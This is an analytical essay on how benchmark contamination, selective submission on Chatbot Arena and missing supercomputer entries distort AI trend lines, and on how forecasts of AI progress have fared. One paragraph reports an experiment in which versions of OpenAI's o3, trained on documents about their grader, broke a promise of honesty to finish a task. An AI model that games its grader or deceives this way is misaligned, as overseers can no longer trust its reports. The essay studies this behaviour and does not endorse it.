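Chen and colleagues tested whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, using 110 problems from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The problems came from SWE-rebench, a test that keeps adding new bug reports. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. If the disguise had lowered its score as much there as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved about 13 of the disguised problems. This is good evidence that the disguise lowered the score on the older problems because the model was familiar with them, though it rests on one model and few successes. The fall from 46.8% on the older problems to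 17.3% on the newer ones is much weaker evidence of familiarity, because nobody matched the two sets for difficulty.

Some of the loss reflects knowledge that is also useful outside the test. Renaming files and functions caused most of the loss, and over 80% of the models' extra actions were spent navigating the code. In one case, a model needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. Knowing where things are in a popular project also helps with real work on that project, but it helps much less with a company's private code.

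OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it found some leaks there too. These were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduced another coding test, compared successful solutions with the original ones and found little similarity. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 to 0.16 on a scale where a copy would score close to 1. This rules out word-for-word copying, but a model could still remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

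### When preparation changes the slope

Like any gap between score and ability, the gain from preparation distorts the slope of a trend line only if its size, in logits, changes over time:

measured growth = growth in ability + growth in the preparation gain

Suppose ability grows by one logit a year. If preparation adds half a logit to every score, measured growth is still one logit a year. If the gain from preparation rises from zero to half a logit over two years, measured growth is 1.25 logits a year. If it falls from half a logit to zero over the same period, measured growth is 0.75 logits a year.

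Practice for MMLU and GSM8K seems to have increased from late 2023, so it made those trends too steep. Leaks in coding benchmarks may have made their trends too flat. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked problems in SWE-bench Verified and a similar test in several programming languages. They asked a model to complete unusual pieces of code from a project, to test whether it had trained on that project, and then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code shortly before the model's training data ended. On open models with known training data, the method produced false alarms less than 10% of the time.

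Removing the leaked problems cut scores by 40% in 2023 but by only 5% in 2025. For example, a model that scored 10% in 2023 would score 6% without the leaked problems, and one that scored 75% in 2025 would score about 71%. The reported scores rise by 3.3 logits and the corrected ones by 3.7, so the reported trend would be too flat. The correction is rough because the remaining problems may be harder or easier than those removed.

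The falling effect of leaks is compatible with OpenAI's view that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the test. A strong model can solve most leaked problems without remembering them, so leaks add little to its total score. The few problems it still fails are often the flawed ones, where memory helps most, so leaks can matter a great deal for the last few points.

Changes in reporting can also alter a trend line's slope. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic checked its Opus 4.7 results on SWE-bench Verified for signs of memorisation and left the suspect problems out of its headline score. A line that joins such a score to earlier, unfiltered ones will tend to be too flat.

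Training can also steer a model towards whatever its grader rewards, even without a leak. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, from different stages of one training run. They trained copies of each on invented documents about what its grader rewards, then gave them a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment measured choices, not benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how many points this adds. But a tendency that grows with training could raise later models' scores more than earlier models', making a trend line too steep.

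## What does choosing which results to submit do to a record?

Publishing only the best of several tries raises a record, but it makes the trend line too steep only while the number of tries is growing. In early 2025, researchers found 27 unreleased Meta models on Chatbot Arena, a leading chatbot leaderboard, and Meta could decide afterwards which one to publish. A record can also be too low because the strongest systems are missing, and it then jumps when one of them appears, as happened on the TOP500 in June 2026.

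### The best of n tries

Suppose a company makes n equally able variants of a model, tests each one and publishes the highest score. The scores differ only by luck. Assume that they follow a normal distribution, and measure x in standard deviations above the mean. One score falls below x with probability Φ(x), and all n scores fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The best score has an even chance of beating x when

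Φ(x)ⁿ = 1/2

With ten variants, Φ(x) must be 0.933, so x is 1.5. With 30 variants it must be 0.977, so x is 2.0. The average best score is slightly higher in both cases (1.54 and 2.04), because now and then one variant gets very lucky. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the averages are:

| Variants tested | Expected best score, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
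| 30 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 25.1 |

Going from one variant to ten adds about 15 points, and going from ten to 30 adds only about five more. Adding another five takes about 100 variants in total.

A company that tests ten variants of every model publishes scores about 15 points too high each time, so its trend has the right slope. If it instead goes from testing one variant to ten over two years, selection adds almost 8 points a year to the slope. Going from ten to 30 over the next two years adds only 2.5 points a year. Selection can therefore produce the same early climb and later flattening as tuning, even if the company tests more variants every year.

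The gain is smaller when the variants are lucky on the same questions. If their scores have correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of closely related models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the source of luck and, on one of the two tests, 0.92 when they treated whole subjects as the source. At those correlations, the best of 27 variants would score 1.5 and 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, respectively, compared with 2.0 for independent variants.

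Luck also inflates the top score when every company submits a single model, because the leader among many entries is usually one of the luckier ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* for SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries. They repeatedly drew random samples of the 500 problems, picked the winner on each sample, and compared its score there with its score on the full set. After rescaling the difference to 500 problems, they concluded that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the record's 13 rises in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

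Individual records on SWE-bench Verified therefore mean little, but selective submission has a small effect on a longer trend. At that level, 0.9 points is about 0.05 logits, while the record rose 0.35 logits in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting its scores.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena then fits a score s to each model so that model i beats model j with probability

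P = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%. The formula lets Arena compare models that were never paired with each other, as long as they were paired with some of the same models. It also assumes that each score comes from an unbiased sample of votes, and a company violates that assumption when it publishes only the variant that happened to score highest.

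In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing Cohere's model to voters less often than its rivals'. When they asked the organisers about this, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private.

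Arena doesn't publish votes on unreleased models, so the researchers collected about 5,900 match-ups from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model to identify itself. They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on Arena's image leaderboard. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Meta's count was probably higher than usual because it was about to release Llama 4.

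### How much private testing adds

In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best added about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper contradicts the main text, giving about 100 points for ten variants.) The gain depends on how much the variants differ, and 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. By the paper's formula, luck accounts for only about 6 points once a model has 3,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between variants.

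Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Luck alone probably doesn't explain that gap, which suggests the spread assumed in the simulation was not absurd, though this is only one pair.

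Private testing also lets companies collect the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. To measure the data's effect, they trained three copies of a model on different mixtures and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from Arena. With no Arena data, the model beat a Meta model 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9% of the time, a relative gain of 112%.

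That improvement would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than choosing the best of 20 variants would add. MMLU scores did not improve, so the gain looks much like what comes from practising a test's format.

Retired models cause a different problem for trend lines. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in match-ups, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the mix of questions changed, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's score reflects the questions asked while it was active, so comparing it with a new model's score mixes progress with changes in the test.

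### The operators' reply

Arena replied that its policy had openly allowed testing of unreleased models since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also objected that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions judged by an AI model, and so wasn't evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overstate the gain for a model trained on similar questions.

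The main dispute was over the size of the selection effect. Arena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a similar technical critique, argues that the simulation's result depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of spread.

Arena's figure is for identical variants, while Singh and colleagues considered different ones more realistic. The two kinds of spread combine as follows:

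total spread² = real spread² + luck²

In one of the paper's examples, the variants' real scores have a spread of 20 points and luck has a spread of 6.3, which combine to 21. The best of 50 variants should then score about 47 points above the average. The paper gives 56 because its approximation runs high. About 43 of the 47 points reflect a better variant. The other four or so are luck, and new votes would remove only those.

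Arena considers the larger part a benefit, because it helps companies find their best model. That is fair if the aim is to predict which chatbot people will prefer. In a forecast of general ability, however, some of those points may reflect gains on this test alone, since the company chose the variant for its appeal to Arena's voters. In April 2025 Arena's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been customised to appeal to human voters, that Meta should have made this clearer, and that they were adding the downloadable version separately (quoted in Willison, 2025).

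### Arena's rules in 2026

Companies can still test several unreleased variants at once. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep each variant up until it has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it. Arena then tells the company the score privately and removes the variant. If a model is already public, nobody can stop its test once it starts, and Arena publishes the result.

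A company that wants Arena to list a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. This rule addresses what went wrong with Llama 4. The April 2026 version of the rules also let companies choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for tests of public models, but the current version doesn't mention this.

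Since 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that was tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes. The new votes fully remove the luck in the original score only if Arena drops the old votes. If it adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, 60% of that luck remains. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models and shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

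Arena can also change scores after publishing them. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of match-up, which tends to involve harder questions, and planned to add earlier votes of this kind going back to March. In June it added Claude Fable 5 to several leaderboards, and in July it recalculated the model's scores on four of them using only votes from 1 July onwards. A forecaster who copies scores from the site at different times can therefore pick up changes that have nothing to do with new models.

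### When the strongest systems are missing

Leaving out strong systems makes a record too low. If the best system is always missing for the same length of time, the trend line still has the right slope. The line becomes too flat when owners start holding systems back and too steep when they stop.

Suppose the best system improves by one doubling a year, and from year two companies wait a year before publishing. The record stands at 0, 1, 1 and 2 doublings in years zero to three. If the companies publish everything in year four, it jumps to 4. A line from year zero to year two rises half a doubling a year, and one from year two to year four rises one and a half. A line from year zero to year four gives the correct rate of one doubling a year.

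China's supercomputers are the clearest real case of selective submission. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that China had stayed off the TOP500 since 2016. James Lin, who helps run a computing centre in Shanghai, told the conference that this was because Chinese centres that appeared on the list tended to end up on a US trade blacklist, which stopped them from buying American chips.

LineShine came online in Shenzhen at the end of 2025 and entered the list at No. 1 in June 2026. Lockwood heard that its designers had to fight officials for permission to submit. Jack Dongarra, who wrote a detailed report on the machine, was told that the designers thought they were allowed to submit because it had no government funding.

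LineShine's Linpack score was 22% above that of El Capitan, the next machine on the list. According to TOP500, the combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops in six months. LineShine accounted for 59% of that increase, so part of the jump reflects a decision to submit its result.

Other large machines are probably still missing from the list. Lockwood mentions a research paper that describes another Chinese machine in the exaflop class. Tenth place in June required only 0.43 exaflops, yet LineShine is the only Chinese machine in the top ten. Lockwood adds that some giant AI systems are also missing.

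A half-year delay hardly affects a supercomputer trend that covers decades, but it matters much more for AI. With time horizons doubling every 89 days, a six-month delay by every company would leave METR's public record about two doublings, or a factor of four, behind.

Arena's rules exclude any model that isn't available to the public worldwide, so a model used only inside a company or offered only to selected customers can't set a record there. Release timing can also bunch records together. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Google model took it back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think this pace is implausible unless companies were testing several variants at once. Developing a new model takes longer than a day, so these dates reflect when companies chose to publish more than when the ability arrived.

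It is harder to show that AI companies leave out benchmarks on which they did badly, because an unpublished result usually leaves no trace and a gap can have other causes. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of leaks and faulty tests, not low scores, but a record series that relies on companies' own announcements still omits OpenAI's newer models. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer ranks fifth on Linpack but has no submitted HPCG result. Judging by a Swiss machine with similar chips, it would probably rank fifth on HPCG too, so the missing result doesn't suggest a poor score.

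### Which safeguards work

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | On Arena in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before publication | Results that break the rules | Tries that nobody submits | No outside auditor |
| Publishing every variant tested | Hidden selection on the leaderboard | Selection inside the company | Public models only |
| Tests run by outsiders | Settings chosen to flatter one model | Private tries on the same leaderboard | Yes |
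| New votes after release | Gains from luck | Variants chosen to suit the voters | Yes |

An audit like the TPC's confirms that a published result is genuine, but a vendor can still try fifty configurations and submit only the best. Arena has no such audit, though it publishes its ranking code and some of its votes so that others can check the calculation.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. The best of three equally able variants scores 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27, so reducing the number from 27 to three would remove more than half of the gain from luck. A limit would also help keep the number of variants constant over time, which matters more for the slope of the trend line.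 But a company could still compare fifty variants on ArenaHard, whose questions are public, and submit only the winner to Arena.

Without such rules, outsiders can still estimate how much hidden testing would be enough to produce a lead by chance. Yang and Chen calculate this under different assumptions about how similar the hidden variants are. They also checked 394 gaps between models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate ranking based on fixed tests. Only three were large enough to rule out ordinary luck, even before allowing for hidden variants.

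AI leaderboards have gone furthest in having outsiders run the tests. Arena's visitors supply the votes, METR runs its own tasks, and Scale AI runs the official leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam. Many other leaderboards still accept companies' own figures. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

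Outside testing can also fill some gaps in a record, because anyone with access to a released AI model can usually test it without the developer's help. Scores for unreleased models and supercomputers still depend on their owners, who can decide not to run the test or not to submit the result.

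## Have forecasts built on AI benchmarks come out too high?

In most scored forecasting contests since 2021, forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores, sometimes by a wide margin. But few of them had simply extended a benchmark's early slope. In 2022, Steinhardt did calculate what the early slope of a new mathematics benchmark implied for a year later, and the result was about 15 percentage points too high.

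### A forecast made before the climb

Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt ran one of the first of these contests. From August 2021, professional forecasters on the Hypermind platform predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that for June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The actual best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. Video recognition also improved faster than forecast, but models' resistance to images altered to fool them improved more slowly.

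Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may have made the misses look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The MATH record stood at 6.9% when the contest began, so the forecasters had no earlier rise to extrapolate from. They would have forecast higher scores if they had known how scores on new benchmarks tend to rise. A reader's comment under Steinhardt's post gives the example of LAMBADA, an older language test, where the record went from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The MATH record then rose in almost exactly the same way. Forecasters therefore have reason to expect a fast early rise on a new benchmark and slower gains after it.

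### The MATH slope, extended and discounted

By July 2022, forecasters could extrapolate from past results on MATH. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) estimated that the record was rising by 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1% by June 2023. Steinhardt thought this was too high because records on other benchmarks had often made huge immediate gains followed by slower ones, and guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed. For MMLU, which had already had more attempts, the guess was 75%.

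The slopes in the table start from the June 2022 records. The results come from Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*.

| Benchmark | June 2022 | Full slope | Discounted slope | Steinhardt's median forecast | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 85% | 71% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 82% | 78% | 82% | about 86% |

On MATH, the discount removed nearly all of the error. The record score had been rising by about 2.0 logits a year and then rose by 0.8, so the percentage scale didn't cause the slowdown either.

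On MMLU, the full slope gave a forecast that was too low, and discounting the slope lowered it further. Steinhardt's own calculation was closer because it started from 74.2%, an estimate of what one model could score by combining the strengths of two existing ones. A trend line through published records would not have included that adjustment. Starting from 74.2%, the discounted slope gives 85%.

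MATH and MMLU were about the same age in 2022, so age doesn't explain why progress slowed on only one of them. The difference is that nearly all of the early rise on MATH came from a single system, Google's Minerva. Its developers had it answer each problem many times and took the most common answer, which added almost 17 points without any change to the model. This one-time gain was about a quarter of the rise, measured in logits. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning step by step and had trained on web pages that kept their formulas, which earlier datasets had often lost.

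But the size of the overshoot depends on the contest's rules. The rules banned calculators, and GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool for running code, according to an August 2023 paper that a reader cited in a comment under Steinhardt's 2023 post. That is almost the score the full slope had predicted for two months earlier. The 69.6% also excludes a method for choosing among answers that added about ten points but had used training data the rules didn't allow.

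### Superforecasters and the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in 2022 from 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

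| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On AI, some of them hadn't kept up with the field. In the first round, the top of their range for MATH in 2024 was 55%, because they hadn't anticipated Minerva, which reached 50% in the summer of 2022.

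Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. This only weakly supports using trend lines to forecast AI benchmarks, because the comparison covers 38 questions on topics ranging from bioweapons to solar power, and many of the quantities being forecast barely changed.

Earlier forecasts of AI progress were more balanced. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 questions resolved by mid-2021, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected slightly too much progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' predictions for 32 milestones with events six years later and judged them about right overall. Forecasts seem to have started coming in too low with the large language models of 2022.

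### Forecasts for 2025

The best-scored recent example is a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, forecast AI scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. Converting the percentages to logits shows how much improvement the forecasters expected and how much occurred:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain (logits) | Actual gain (logits) |
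|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Some forecasters who predicted low scores on Cybench reasoned only that the test looked hard and did not extrapolate its trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous.

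Forecasts were clearly too high only for SWE-bench Verified. The forecasters' median was 88%, higher than the 87% of problems that at least one of the models Epoch AI had run could solve. To explain their forecasts, they cited companies' work on the benchmark and how quickly scores approach the maximum once they start to climb.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, made the same mistake on the same benchmark. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress overall had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that estimate to roughly 75% in July 2026.

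The scenario is therefore the main example of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred, but it relied on more than a trend line. It also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so an overshoot could come from that assumption as easily as from a misleading slope. Its revenue forecast was slightly too low. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion.

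### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the outcomes most. AI experts did better but were still too low, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

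| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
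| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low, and most forecasters had predicted even lower scores. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, but the record was nearly that high more than three years earlier.

Todd's explanation is directly about slopes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so discounting the new trend was a mistake. Todd also admits to not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

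These misses are correlated. If AI improves faster than expected, nearly every AI forecast from that period will be too low, so a long list of misses may reflect a single surprise. The record is good evidence that forecasters misjudged AI progress in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that they will misjudge progress in 2028 in the same direction.

### How a forecast can be too low while the score overstates ability

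A score can beat a forecast because ability grew faster than expected, because tuning added more than expected, or both. Suppose a forecaster expects growth in ability to raise a score by one logit in a year and ignores tuning. If the score rises two logits, one from ability and one from tuning, the forecaster was right about ability but predicted a score one logit too low. Someone who had extended the previous year's two-logit rise would have predicted the score correctly but overstated the growth in ability by a factor of two.

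Early slopes may therefore still exaggerate progress, even though these forecasts were too low. Finding out why scores rose faster than people expected requires evidence that developers can't easily improve by preparing for a test.

### Open problems, revenue and work

For FrontierMath, the best such evidence comes from unsolved problems, because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had found. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list (seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize) was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that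 finding new ideas would be much harder for AI than answering difficult questions with known answers.

These results make it very unlikely that the rise on FrontierMath was mostly test-only gain. But we can't use them to estimate a growth rate, because people choose which problems to give to AI and hear mainly about the successes, so the number of solved problems isn't measured against a fixed set of questions. Mathematics is also unusually easy to grade automatically, and real progress there may not carry over to fields that are harder to grade.

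Revenue covers far more kinds of work than benchmarks do, and customers have a reason to stop paying for a model that only does well on tests. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the miss, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

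But revenue also rises when companies buy AI for the first time, even if the models haven't improved since the previous year. This growth is temporary because each customer can start buying only once. So a trend line through the first few years of sales reflects both better models and wider adoption, much as one through a new benchmark's records reflects both better systems and tuning. Todd's only forecast that may turn out too high is that the leading companies' revenue will reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

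Workers' output is closer to what most people want to forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of one means no speed-up, so they estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles and extrapolate that trend to the point where AI could replace the engineers.

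This slope is sensitive to its starting point. With uplift at 1.4 today, the gain has doubled in a year if uplift was 1.2 a year ago, but quadrupled if it was 1.1. Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project report that they had to lower such a starting point, their estimate of uplift in early 2025, which left their estimate for the end of that year close to the scenario's original starting value. Engineers' own reports of how much faster they work may also overstate the uplift.

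A field study could do better than a benchmark by randomly assigning real tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the finished work. It would count the time people spend checking and fixing the AI's output, which a benchmark score leaves out. But such a study takes months, and newer models have usually been released by the time the results appear. It also measures the speed-up on individual tasks, which can be much larger than the speed-up on a whole project if other steps slow the project down.

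Economy-wide figures are the hardest to tune for and the slowest to respond. Todd found that AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, as most forecasters, including Todd, had expected.

### Do the gains carry over to research?

The dispute over what benchmark gains mean for timelines now centres on whether AI can take over AI research. The AI Futures Project has become much more confident that it soon will. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually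 everything before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, rather than on a benchmark. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

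An argument based on the speed of research avoids the problems of test scores, but parts of the forecast still rely on short trends. One of its supporting calculations extends engineers' self-reported uplift and arrives at mid-2028. Another extends a graph Anthropic had only recently published of how much of its research AI had automated, and arrives at late 2027. New measures like these could also climb early on, as staff learn to hand over the tasks that are easiest to automate. METR's estimate is also very uncertain.

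In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published on the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they doubt that the usual tests measure progress towards automating it. Most of those tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

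A rejected paper shows a gap, but one round of reviews can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would show how the gap changes over time. Results on METR's latest tasks fit Kapoor and colleagues' view so far, since models did badly at designing useful evaluations while their time horizons on checkable work kept lengthening.

Both sides could be right about the present, since AI could double the speed of research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. They disagree about what happens next, because an AI that replaces researchers must also do that open-ended work. If AI is improving much more slowly at that work, a forecast based on today's speed-up will predict the replacement of researchers too early, even if every benchmark forecast behind it was too low.

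### When a discount would have helped

Discounting the early slope helped on MATH in 2022 because Steinhardt could identify gains that were partly used up. A similar discount would have helped on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 because companies had already worked hard on that benchmark, scores were near the maximum, and some of the remaining problems had faulty tests.

FrontierMath was also young, having appeared in late 2024, but there a discount would have hurt. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% within weeks. The table shows what a forecaster at the end of 2025, with the record at 40.7%, would have predicted for September 2026 by extending the past year's growth in logits:

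| Starting score in late 2024 | Full slope | Slope cut to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 91% | 77% |
| 24% (after o3) | 55% | 49% |

The record reached 94%. Cutting the slope to 60% of its original value, as Steinhardt had done for MATH, would have lowered the forecast by 14 points if the line started before o3. Treating o3's jump as an artefact of a new benchmark and leaving it out would have lowered the forecast by 36 points. The jump looked much like Minerva's on MATH, but this time growth over the following two years kept pace with it.

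Discounting would have been an even bigger mistake with METR's time horizons. The original trend line, which doubled every 212 days, gives about eight hours for November 2026, but by then the best models were completing tasks that take a person about a working week. Cutting the growth rate to 60% of its original value would have lowered the forecast to 3.4 hours, about a twelfth of the actual figure. METR's testing method had left little early gain for a discount to remove. The line that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks together did far better without any discount. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 and using their conversion from capability to time horizon, it gives roughly 40 hours for November 2026.

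## How should a forecaster correct a trend line?

Tuning and real progress can produce the same series of record scores, so a forecaster can't correct a trend line by studying the scores alone. The best extra evidence comes from retesting an old system with current methods. Without that evidence, a correction depends on an assumption about how tuning behaves, and assumptions that fit the scores almost equally well can lead to forecast dates that are years apart.

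### Benchmark age and date rise together

Every year that passes also makes a benchmark a year older. Suppose capability grows by β doublings a year, tuning adds γ doublings a year, and the benchmark came out on date L. If a is the starting level, then

score = a + β × date + γ × (date − L) = (a − γL) + (β + γ) × date

The slope of a line through the scores is β + γ. If the scores double 1.5 times a year, capability may account for all 1.5 doublings, or for only 0.5, with tuning accounting for the other 1. Collecting more scores would make the estimate of the total more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from tuning.

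Researchers who study ageing have the same problem, because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. They can't easily separate the effects of getting older, living in a particular period and belonging to a generation. *Age period cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) warns that nobody can estimate the straight-line part of these effects without a strong assumption about at least one of them. Methods that seem to avoid such assumptions have hidden ones.

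The curved part of a trend line is easier to correct. *Age period cohort models* (2018) separates the effects of age, period and cohort into linear and non-linear components. Doing this for benchmarks launched in different years could show whether score trends tend to bend at a certain benchmark age or on a certain date. It couldn't detect tuning that adds the same amount to scores every year.

### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

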